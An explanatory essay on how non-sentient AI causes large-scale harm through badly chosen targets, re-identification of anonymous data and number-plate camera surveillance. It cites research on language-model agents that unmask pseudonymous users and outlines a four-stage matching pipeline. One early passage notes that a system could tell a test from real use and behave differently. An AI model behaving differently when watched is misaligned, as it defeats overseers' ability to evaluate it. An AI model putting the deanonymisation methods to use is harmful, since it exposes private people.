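# How ordinary, non-sentient AI could cause large-scale harm: surveillance, tracking and unintended consequences

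## Why AI can do harm without feelings, malice or plans of its own

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and technology of machines that process information in sophisticated ways, such as matching faces, translating text, steering cars and choosing which posts a person sees. Much of the AI in daily use is narrow, meaning that each system does one such job. Narrow systems can cause large-scale harm without feelings, malice or plans of their own. They can identify the wrong person, reveal what someone meant to keep private, or optimise strongly for a target that their owner chose badly.

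Public argument about AI risk often assumes an AI with feelings, malice or plans of its own. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason when they debate the subject, found four speakers who based their arguments on a hostile uprising of machines, and four who argued that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that expert discussion of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, often brings in consciousness and sentience too.

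### Sentience, malice, agency and capability

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as feeling pain. (Many of the sources below use "consciousness" instead, but the difference does not matter here.) Malice is the wish to do harm. Agency is the making and pursuing of plans. Capability is how well a system performs a task. Something can easily have some of these without the others. A mouse is sentient but cannot match passport photographs. Face-matching software does this very well but makes no plans. A chess program plans within the game, but nobody thinks it wants to harm its opponent.

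Even a very intelligent system can lack agency. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats agency as intelligence plus goals and the means of acting on the world ("affordances"). Agency doesn't require sentience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a completely unconscious system could still distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, which is a safety problem.

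AI can cause harm through surveillance and badly chosen targets whether or not it is sentient. Whether any AI system is sentient remains an open question, and *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes that uncertainty as the central difficulty in treating such systems responsibly.

Many arguments for AI catastrophe don't depend on AI having feelings or ill will. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, for example, requires neither malice nor consciousness, but it does require superhuman agents whose goals differ from ours. The argument that ordinary AI systems could cause large-scale harm doesn't require agents at all.

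A social media feed can do harm without feelings, malice or plans of its own. For each user, the software estimates the probability of a click on every candidate post, puts the likeliest at the top, records what the user does, and corrects its estimates. This is optimisation, a search for the action or setting that scores highest on a chosen measure. The measure here is clicks, a proxy that the company can count in place of what people care about, which is being glad they looked. If posts that make people angry draw slightly more clicks, the software will gradually rank them higher, even though nobody at the company decided that it should, and it needs no concept of anger to do so.

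The harm in this example depends on a capable process, a target that differs from what people want, and wide deployment. A poor predictor would never find the pattern, and a feed with forty users would affect only those forty people. The gap between clicks and satisfaction is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it.

### Wiener's bottle factory and Russell's thought experiment

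Norbert Wiener raised this worry before the feeds existed, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. The impressive learning machines of the time played checkers, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener took this as proof that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and asked what would happen when people gave them more serious work.

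One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The factory does what the program specifies, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games, because it can't learn from real ones. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but destroy the country.

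Wiener found that such disasters happen when people communicate their purpose to the machine incompletely and cannot intervene efficiently once it has started. He therefore advised making certain, before starting such a machine, that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what its owners truly want. Intervening is hard partly because of the machine's speed and partly because operators lack information, so they may not know when to use an off switch. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work well but who falls over because he gets no signal about where his limbs are.

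The same article also takes seriously the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to dominate mankind, so Wiener was not concerned only with mundane harm. But the harm in his bottle factory example doesn't depend on that prediction, because it requires only a bad instruction and an owner who is slow to react.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". He asks the reader to imagine analysing a program and finding that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. Learning that running the program also creates a form of machine consciousness wouldn't change the prediction, because the prediction came from the code. In a 2014 comment quoted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Russell said the concern was high-quality decisions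 in the service of a goal that may not match human values, "not spooky emergent consciousness".

The thought experiment removes feelings and hatred but still involves a plan. Russell's click-maximising feed is a better example of harm without one. Russell calls it "not particularly intelligent", yet it reaches billions of people. Russell also claims that such algorithms learn to alter users' minds to earn more clicks, and that the consequences include a resurgence of fascism. The 2019 passage gives no measurements to support these claims, but the basic point about targets and reach doesn't depend on them.

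*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that sentience matters, because provably non-conscious AI would lower the risk of human extinction. An AI that believed itself conscious might regard itself as a "utility monster", a being whose wellbeing counts for so much that a strict utilitarian would sacrifice everyone else to it, and might conclude that killing all humans was morally right. But this danger comes from the AI's belief that it is conscious, and a system with no experiences could act on the same mistaken belief. The paper also acknowledges that people could still use non-conscious AI in incredibly dangerous ways, so its argument does not rule out large-scale harm from ordinary AI.

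### Misuse, accident and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accident. Misuse means that a person uses AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with a fake video made to disrupt an election. An accident means that the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the fault that made it fail.

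Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from how many actors and systems interact, with no single culprit or fault. They illustrate this with the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this reading is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list the erosion of privacy among the possible structural harms of AI, since AI makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and profit from.

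If one person behaving differently would have prevented the harm, it is probably fair to call it misuse or an accident. If somebody else would soon have done the same thing for the same reasons, the problem is structural.

Real cases mix accidents, recklessness and bad incentives. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber was involved in a fatal crash, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash involved some of each cause, and intuition is not enough to classify cases like this one.

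### Who acted, and what did they intend?

Russell and fellow Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch sort harms more finely in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), based on accountability. Their decision tree has six end points, depending on whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

| Type of risk | Who created the technology, and what they expected | Example |
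|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators, with no group primarily accountable | Trading programs from many firms interact and crash a market |
| Bigger than expected | A unified group that expected no major impact | Others repurpose a research prototype |
| Worse than expected | A group that expected a major impact but no substantial risk | A popular product creates problems and partly solves them for its users alone |
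| Wilful indifference | A group that foresaw harm without intending it | Misinformation or mental illness as a side effect of profit |
| Criminal weaponisation | A non-state group that intended harm | Delivery-drone software carries explosives |
| State weaponisation | State actors who intended harm | AI in war, civil war or law enforcement |

Critch and Russell borrowed the method from safety engineering, where a tree of exhaustive yes-or-no questions assigns every failure to a category. They concede that exhaustiveness guarantees very little by itself, since one could also sort disasters exhaustively by whether the day of the month was a prime number. Their tree is useful if it shows where to look for risks and whom to regulate.

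Unintended side effects fall mostly under "bigger than expected" and "worse than expected". One invented story in *TASRA* is about an email assistant that improves whenever users send the message it suggests. Users accept more suggestions when the accompanying explanation makes them nervous about the recipient. Over the years the assistant gives them more and more reasons to worry, and a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. The company did not design the assistant to do this, but if it notices the pattern and carries on because the product is profitable, the harm falls under wilful indifference instead.

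Surveillance is harder to classify. It is usually deliberate and often lawful, but intending to watch people is not the same as intending to harm them. A police force that buys face-matching software to find burglars would not describe what it does as "state weaponisation", although Critch and Russell put law enforcement in that category. If the force knows that the software will lead to some wrongful arrests and accepts them, wilful indifference fits better. Where location data passes from a phone app through several data brokers (companies that collect, combine and sell personal data) to a government office, responsibility is diffuse. A tool that a city introduced for traffic and later used against protesters had a bigger effect than its makers expected. Part of the difficulty is that the tree sorts mainly by what the creators intended, while in surveillance the buyer's intentions often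 matter more.

### When people supply the plan

A system without agency can also do damage when people direct it. A well-known version of the argument for AI catastrophe describes a single machine that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve. Only the superior performance has to be in the machine, because people can supply the planning and understanding. An intelligence agency, for example, could use software that excels at breaking into networks and manipulating opinion but never sets itself a goal. Its officers would choose the targets, decide when to strike and when to hide, and protect the operation from discovery. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no agency and relied on years of human planning and intelligence work.

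If AI becomes capable before it can plan dependably, this kind of danger could come sooner than danger from an AI with ambitions of its own. The officers and the software together still have all three properties, so the argument only changes where the agency lies. That matters in practice because people have to talk to one another, spend money and give orders, which leaves evidence for investigators, and existing laws already apply to them. Their limited attention also restricts how many systems they can direct at once.

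The agency's software does the job its owner chose, as the bottle factory's does, but the agency's job is itself harmful. That makes this deliberate misuse rather than mundane harm, and the remedy starts with the person giving the orders. The distinction depends on the user's purpose, not on how advanced the software is, and it isn't sharp. A government that lawfully tracks its critics may sincerely describe the purpose as public order, while the critics experience the tracking as an attack.

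### Why scale matters

A prejudiced loan officer turns away some of the customers at one branch. A lender that builds the same prejudice into a scoring model turns away the same kind of customer at every branch, and if its rivals buy the model, those customers have nowhere else to borrow. The model applies one bias to every application, without the differences between loan officers that would partly cancel it out.

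A small change to a feed's ranking formula may take only an afternoon to make. If the feed has a billion users who each see a hundred posts a day, and the change alters one placement in a thousand, it alters a hundred million placements daily.

The effect of many copies also isn't always the effect of one copy multiplied. *TASRA* gives the example of a bot that persuades somebody to spend a lunch break in New York's Central Park. One person would have a pleasant walk, but if a million copies persuaded a million people on the same day, the park would be too crowded for anyone to enjoy. In a darker story, an advice bot does well in a six-month trial and then spreads to more than half of all young adults. It often suggests getting some distance from whatever is causing stress. A user who was the only one among their friends to get this advice might briefly think about quitting a job and then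 forget it. When the user's friends have all had the same advice, quitting looks normal, and groups of them leave work or college together. The trial could not have revealed this, because it never recruited whole groups of friends. The story is fiction, but real trials that test a product on individuals can also miss effects that appear only when it is released to a whole society.

### From large-scale harm to existential catastrophe

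Three degrees of harm need separate names, but writers on AI use the terms for the most serious harms loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that a single article by Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most prominent scientists, apparently used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

Large-scale harm is harm at the level of a society. It includes damage to shared systems such as finance or supply chains. As Critch and Russell specify, it also includes harm to individuals once that harm is widespread enough, so thousands of wrongful arrests would qualify.

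A catastrophe is far worse. It might kill millions of people or destroy the institutions that keep a large society fed and governed, but recovery would still be possible. Any exact threshold for what counts as a catastrophe is a convention.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* would reserve "existential" primarily for extinction, which is clearer. But the wider definition matters for surveillance because it includes a permanent worldwide tyranny, which could leave billions of people alive. An existential catastrophe must be permanent as well as severe. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a terrible catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

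"Existential" also has a philosophical sense. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023) argues that people who hand everyday judgements to algorithms will gradually lose the ability to make them, which would diminish human life even though the species survived. The essay dismissed catastrophe partly because AI was then far from planning towards goals, a premise that no longer holds. Its account of lost judgement does not depend on that premise, and describes a possible large-scale harm. Showing that this harm could lead to an existential catastrophe would take a further argument, such as the accumulative risk argument that many smaller harms can weaken a society until it cannot recover from a shock.

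## How scattered data becomes a profile of a named person

Surveillance is probably the most direct way for ordinary AI to affect a whole population, and it begins with records that look harmless on their own. A phone company logs which mast a handset used at 8:14 this morning. A film site stores a user's five-star rating of a documentary. Neither record matters much until someone joins it to others and finds out whose they are. Researchers use the terms de-anonymisation and re-identification for working out which real person an anonymous or pseudonymous record belongs to.

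### One person's data, from collection to query

Anna is a hypothetical nurse whom nobody suspects of anything. Her weather app logs her location every few minutes alongside an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone. Denying the app access to her location helps less than she might expect if it can still detect nearby Wi-Fi routers. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals*, a study of students' phones, found that a typical phone had detected 22,000 routers, but that knowing the positions of about 20 was enough to locate its owner 90% of the time.

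Anna's browser loads scripts from advertising firms, which recognise her by a cookie or by the browser's particular mix of fonts, screen size and settings. Her car passes cameras that read number plates. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, a critical account of the American industry, one company, Flock Safety, scans twenty billion vehicles a month and stores the records in a searchable national database. In the evenings Anna posts on Reddit about films and night shifts under a made-up name.

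AI adds little to the collection of phone and browser data, because ordinary logging software is enough. It matters more for the cameras, where image recognition turns a picture of traffic into a plate number, a place and a time.

The app's owner sells the location log to a data broker, who buys logs from many other apps and joins the rows that share an advertising identifier. Advertisers buy this data, and so do government offices. Machine learning helps the broker guess that a phone and a laptop belong to the same person when they share no identifier, and sort people into groups that advertisers will pay for.

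Anna's file still has no name on it, but it shows that her phone is at one address at night and at a hospital during her shifts, and a voter list shows who lives at that address. Her Reddit posts used to be fairly safe from this kind of linking because matching software needed columns of comparable values, but large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read prose.

Inference then adds details that no record contains, such as an illness suggested by weekly visits to a certain clinic. Finally, somebody queries the file. This used to require a database language and a fairly good idea of what to look for. With a language model, an analyst can ask in plain English which hospital workers in the city have been complaining about their employer, and get a list with reasons.

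### Why a few facts are enough

A combination of facts about Anna can be unique to her even if she shares each fact with thousands of people. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used 1990 census summaries to estimate that 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%, had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode), sex and date of birth. The share was 53% when she used town instead of ZIP code, and 18% when she used county.

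*Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (2018) assumes that everyone is under 78, which gives 78 × 365 × 2 = 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex. An average ZIP code has about 9,330 residents, so most combinations go unused and many of the rest belong to only one person. If birth dates were spread evenly, the chance that none of the other 9,329 residents shared a given resident's combination would be (1 − 1/56,940)^9,329, or about 85%.

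Real populations are less even. Golle repeated the exercise with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. This is well below Sweeney's figure, but it still means that most Americans have a unique combination of three facts that people routinely give on forms.

To name someone whose combination of facts is unique, an attacker also needs a second list that has the same facts and a name. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* recounts Sweeney's earliest example, in which she used a voter list to identify the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. She later tried the method on volunteers who had put their DNA data online as part of a project. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that 579 of them had given all three facts, and that she named 241 of those, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the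 names, counting nicknames as correct.

Places and times can single people out in much the same way. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues analysed fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location hourly, and only to the nearest antenna, yet four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. For Anna, these might be her home at midnight, the hospital at seven, a swimming pool on Tuesday and her mother's street on Sunday. Making the data coarser helps little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would keep about four-fifths of it.

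The 95% figure does not hold everywhere. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers in Shenzhen, China, and that more points never raised the share much above 80%.

Identifying people also gets harder as the group grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) provides a way to predict this effect. In its example, a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. The drop is much smaller with location data. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that four location points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

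People's tastes can also identify them. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

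Their method scores every record by how well it fits what the attacker knows. A match on a film is weighted by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so an obscure film counts for more than a popular one. The method accepts the best record only if its score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations, and otherwise reports no match. This works because the data is sparse, meaning that for most subscribers, nobody else in the dataset had a closely similar list of films.

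Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved that the number of facts an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. If each yes-or-no answer halves the number of candidates, it takes about 19 answers to pick one subscriber out of 480,189 and 33 to pick one person out of eight billion.

To show that the Netflix records could be linked to names, the researchers compared them with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database. They used only a few dozen of the site's users, because its terms restricted automated copying, and found two of them in the Netflix data. Both matches were very strong, at 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate. This shows that the method can work, but two matches are too few to estimate how many subscribers were at risk.

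### What language models changed

These classical attacks required experts to write matching software for each dataset. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, meaning language models that can use tools and choose their own next steps, on the Netflix problem with only general instructions in English. From two deliberately distorted ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right record among 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56–60% for the 2008 method. Claude 4.5 found it in 53.3%, so the improvement depended on the model. With eight ratings, both models did about as well as the old method, without anyone having to design an algorithm for them.

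More importantly, the data no longer has to be in a table. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They took 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed names, links and usernames from what the users had written, and gave a summary of the rest to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of the users, or 67% (its recall). It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer otherwise, so 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision). Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

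Lermen and colleagues then built a four-stage system for matching two large collections of profiles. First, a language model extracts revealing details from each person's posts. Software then searches for the candidates whose details are closest in meaning, and a stronger model reasons about this shortlist and picks a match. Finally, the system calibrates its confidence in each match so that the attacker can discard doubtful ones.

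The system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At a threshold where 99% of its claimed matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the true matches. An adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method found 0.1%. Searching by meaning without the reasoning stage found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from a model reading and comparing the candidates.

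A harder test used only opinions about films. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between the main film forum and some smaller ones, then tried to match the halves. At 99% precision they matched only 2.8% of users. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places, which left little to compare. People who write more are much easier to find. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

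The 67% figure is probably much too high for ordinary users. Researchers can only check an identification if they already know the answer, so they tested people who had publicly linked their accounts and presumably didn't mind being found. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones, even after editing. They argue that their recall may therefore be too high, but that a careful attacker would have no reason to make more wrong guesses about other people. That seems plausible, although precision also depends on how many of the attacker's targets are in the collection.

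Tests on people who were really anonymous show lower identification rates. The AI company Anthropic has published interviews about how professionals use AI, with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists interviewed and judged that their agent had found nine. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other occupations, and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. They used a small model, and a better one would probably identify more people, but many have left too little public information for any model to identify them.

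Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so that they could check every answer. The five best set-ups each named 47–48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Three open-weight models named 15–28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

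The newest models are strikingly good at this last task. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 single texts and asked who wrote them, with no web access and no list of candidates. It correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous machine-learning conference reviews, none of which had been public. For comments by Redditors with more than 500 posts in the past year, it gave the right username 69% of the time. As recently as January 2025, Rocher and colleagues listed writing style among the techniques that did not scale to large populations. Success depends heavily on how much of a person's writing was in the training data, so academics and prolific posters are at much greater risk than somebody like Anna, who has a few dozen comments.

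An agent may also identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of ten-row tables that had exactly one person in common, and asked routine business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0–25%. The small tables made linking easy, but an analyst with no interest in anyone's identity could still be shown a person's name.

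### Traits that nobody disclosed

Once a record is linked to a name, so is anything that can be inferred from it, and language models are good at making such inferences. Suppose Anna never says where she lives, but complains that the tram was packed after a home match and mentions snow on a particular date. Each remark rules out most cities, and together they may leave only one.

Staab and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that AI models can infer location, occupation and income from ordinary posts with high accuracy. Lermen and colleagues cite this finding and a later system called AutoProfiler as the basis for their own extraction stage. In AutoProfiler, four cooperating agents inferred sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts and were right 85–92% of the time. The agents use the same clues a skilled human investigator would notice, at much lower cost.

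In December 2026 researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the evaluation group METR published *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, which combined inference and identification. A report on the paper by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), describes dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers, averaging 12,800 words and 12 photographs and costing about $100 each. Of the 89 volunteers who read theirs in full, 80% found at least one thing that shocked them, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. For one volunteer, the AI compared the dates of two relationships, found that they overlapped, and so uncovered an affair the volunteer had believed was well hidden.

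The volunteers gave the dossiers an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, so some of the contents were wrong. Unlike the volunteers, someone profiled in secret doesn't get to see the mistakes. A confident summary can also hide weak inferences. Narayanan and Shmatikov wondered whether one subscriber's low rating for *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, implied something about his physical size. The rating might have been related to his size, or he might have found the film dull.

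In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' searches with the names removed. Ko and colleagues picked 40 of these search histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up. An AI agent with web access then identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Once a history is linked to a name, any searches in it about illness, debt or a family crisis can be tied to that person too.

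### The falling cost of following someone

A determined investigator could have found most of this information long before AI, but the expense of collecting it protected people. In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Lawyers and privacy researchers say information has "practical obscurity" when it stays private because it costs more to collect than it is worth, even though nothing forbids collecting it.

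Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, compared the costs of different ways to track a person. Following a car covertly takes five cars with one agent in each. At their estimates of $50 an hour per agent and $5 an hour per car, this costs $275 an hour, or $184,800 over 28 days. A phone company would report a customer's location over the same period for $30 to $2,800, or $0.04 to $4.17 an hour. The table shows their figures, and the 2026 cost of an AI profile, multiplied by a million people.

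| Method | Per hour | One person | A million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars, 28 days | $275 | $184,800 | $184.8 billion |
| GPS device on the car, 28 days | $0.36 | $240 | $240 million |
| Location from the phone company, 28 days | $0.04–$4.17 | $30–$2,800 | $30 million–$2.8 billion |
| AI search for the person behind an account, 2026 | – | $1–$4 | $1–4 million |
| Full AI dossier, 2026 | – | about $100 | about $100 million |

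Finding enough agents to tail a million people would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Keeping five agents on duty around the clock takes about 17 agents for each target, or 17 million in all, if each works the 50 hours a week that Bankston and Soltani assume.

The prices in the table are for different things. Police tail someone to learn where that person is now, and use an AI search to learn who wrote a set of posts. The phone prices date from 2009. Bankston and Soltani also left out the cost of equipment and of studying the location data afterwards. The second omission matters a good deal here because a month of coordinates for a million people is useless until somebody reads it, and language models have made reading it cheap.

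The price of an AI search is also per attempt, so failed attempts add to the cost of each correct name. At the success rate on Hacker News, a correct name would cost about $1.50 to $6. If only 3% of a more typical population could be identified, each correct name would cost $33 to $133, still less than the cost of half an hour of covert pursuit by car. If a million attempts named the wrong person as often as those on Hacker News did, about 74,000 people would have somebody else's posts attached to their names.

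The December 2026 study offers a closer like-for-like comparison. 爱范儿 reports that $16 of AI work matched what professional private detectives found for nearly $300. That makes the AI about eighteen times cheaper, a much smaller difference than the factors of thousands in the table. But there are too few private detectives to investigate a whole city, while a buyer of computing time can run the same search on everyone in it.

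Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. The evidence supports this conclusion for people who post a lot. It seems too strong for people who have shared little publicly, because Wen and Li could match only 43 of 1,250 interviews, though that number will rise as models improve and people leave more information in public.

### What protection remains

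Legal limits could replace the limit that high costs once placed on surveillance. Bankston and Soltani proposed that when a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper than the old one, American courts should treat its use as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule would cover both GPS and phone tracking, but it would not restrain a private company or a stalker, because it concerns constitutional limits on government.

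Publishers can remove more than names from their data, with mixed results. In a sample of 143 of Wen and Li's interviews, the average attacker identified 75.1% of the people. When software masked the names of people, places and organisations, the average fell to 62.0%, but at least one of the twelve attackers still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Masking software leaves ordinary phrases in place, and these often identify people, as when a job description appears next to a project and a period of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34.2%, but researchers who need accurate interviews can't use ones full of invented facts.

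Developers can instruct their models not to identify people. This cut the average to 21.6%, the best result in the comparison. However, in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name while searching, so anyone with access to the search logs could read it. Ko and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced linking almost to zero but could make a model less useful. When a user asked about a specific person, Claude 4.5's success at the assigned task fell from 99% to 45%, while GPT-5's fell only from 87% to 82%. Someone running an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

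Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably detect such attacks, because each step looks like an innocent request to summarise, search or rank. They place somewhat more emphasis on the sites that hold the posts, which can limit how fast anyone downloads user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures make identification somewhat harder again, but not impossible, and they don't affect copies that others already hold.

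People can reduce their exposure by writing less, leaving out distinctive details and keeping separate accounts for separate subjects. Past exposure is harder to repair. Narayanan and Shmatikov pointed out in 2008 that once someone has linked a record to a real name, a new pseudonym that repeats facts from the record can be traced to the same person. If Anna switched to a new Reddit account, she would also have to stop discussing the films she had written about before.

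## How everyday tracking becomes mass surveillance

On her way to work, Anna drives past a camera that reads number plates. Her town probably bought it to find stolen cars, and she may well have supported that. A few years later, police in another state can use the same camera to find out who drove to a protest, although nobody has voted on the change. This is function creep, the use of data or tools beyond their original purpose. Most of the steps are small and taken for sensible reasons, so a country can end up with mass surveillance that nobody planned.

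### From stolen cars to protests

The best-known American network of number-plate cameras belongs to Flock Safety, founded in 2017. Its roadside cameras photograph every vehicle that passes. They record the plate, make, model, colour and bumper stickers, and sometimes capture images of people, according to *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026). If the plate is on a list of stolen cars, the software alerts the police.

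Checking a license plate against a list takes seconds, and New Hampshire requires police to delete the record of any car not on a list within three minutes. Flock used to store every record for 30 days by default. Longer storage can help solve crimes, because a detective may not learn until a week later that a burglar drove a red van. But it also gives police a month of movements for every other driver who passed, nearly all of them innocent.

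The next step is to join the databases, so that police can follow a car's journey through many towns instead of seeing only when it entered and left one. Silva (2026), in *What to know about Flock Safety*, attributes the company's rapid growth partly to a feature that lets police search nationwide. Coin Center, a policy group that mostly works on cryptocurrency, argues that this sharing makes local police departments part of something like a national surveillance effort. The technology can work without such sharing. According to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026), a competitor called Verkada says it has no national network and lets customers see only their own data. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, objects that Flock also links its plate records to data brokers' files, which can connect a car to much more of its owner's life.

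Access to the data also widens. Figueroa reports that any police force with a Flock contract can search the database without a warrant. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, has no such contract, but it can ask a force that does to run a search. The news site 404 Media, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made at the federal government's request, as an informal favour to it, or with a possible immigration focus. Flock staff can have access as well. A resident of Dunwoody, a city near Atlanta, discovered through a public records request that Flock employees had viewed camera feeds from a Jewish community centre.

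By this stage, police can use the cameras for a new purpose without any new decision, because an officer looking for a protester uses the same search box as one looking for a burglar. In police search logs, the EFF found hundreds of searches related to protests in 2025, at least 38 of them by police in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Some of these may have been ordinary police work on crimes committed at a protest, but the town councils that approved the cameras had no say in what the searches were for.

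AI also lets the software pick out people no officer was looking for. According to the ACLU, Flock's original product helped police follow up suspicions they already had, but a newer feature creates suspicion by analysing driving patterns for signs of organised crime. *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of Maria, who has never been arrested and is driving to a peaceful protest in Chicago when a camera reads the pro-immigration slogan on her bumper and sends an automatic alert. Flock's cameras do record bumper stickers. The article appeared in Lawfare, a journal of national security law, and the libertarian Cato Institute reposted it, so the worry isn't confined to the left.

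### How large the network is, and who checks it

The commonly cited figure of more than 120,000 Flock cameras comes from the ACLU, which repeats it in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (Marlow, 2026). Sources outside the ACLU are less precise but also describe a very large network. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired a hearing on Flock in September 2026, spoke of tens of thousands of cameras across almost every state, Roll Call reported. In May, the Washington Post counted more than 6,000 communities with Flock readers, in an article excerpted on the blog Ethics, Info, Tech (2026).

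In August, after dozens of cases of police abuse, Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and required audits of searches, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Flock Safety privacy changes*. Marlow accepts that one of the changes might be an improvement but regards most of the others as public relations.

The shorter storage period protects people less than it may seem to. Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles, so the twenty billion scans a month attributed to Flock would mean an average of about 70 sightings per vehicle. A week's storage would still hold about 16 sightings per vehicle, and four data points were enough to single out most people in de Montjoye and colleagues' phone records. The number varies widely, since a commuter may pass the same camera twice a day and a farmer may never pass one. Still, seven days of scans will often be enough to show where somebody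 lives, works and worships.

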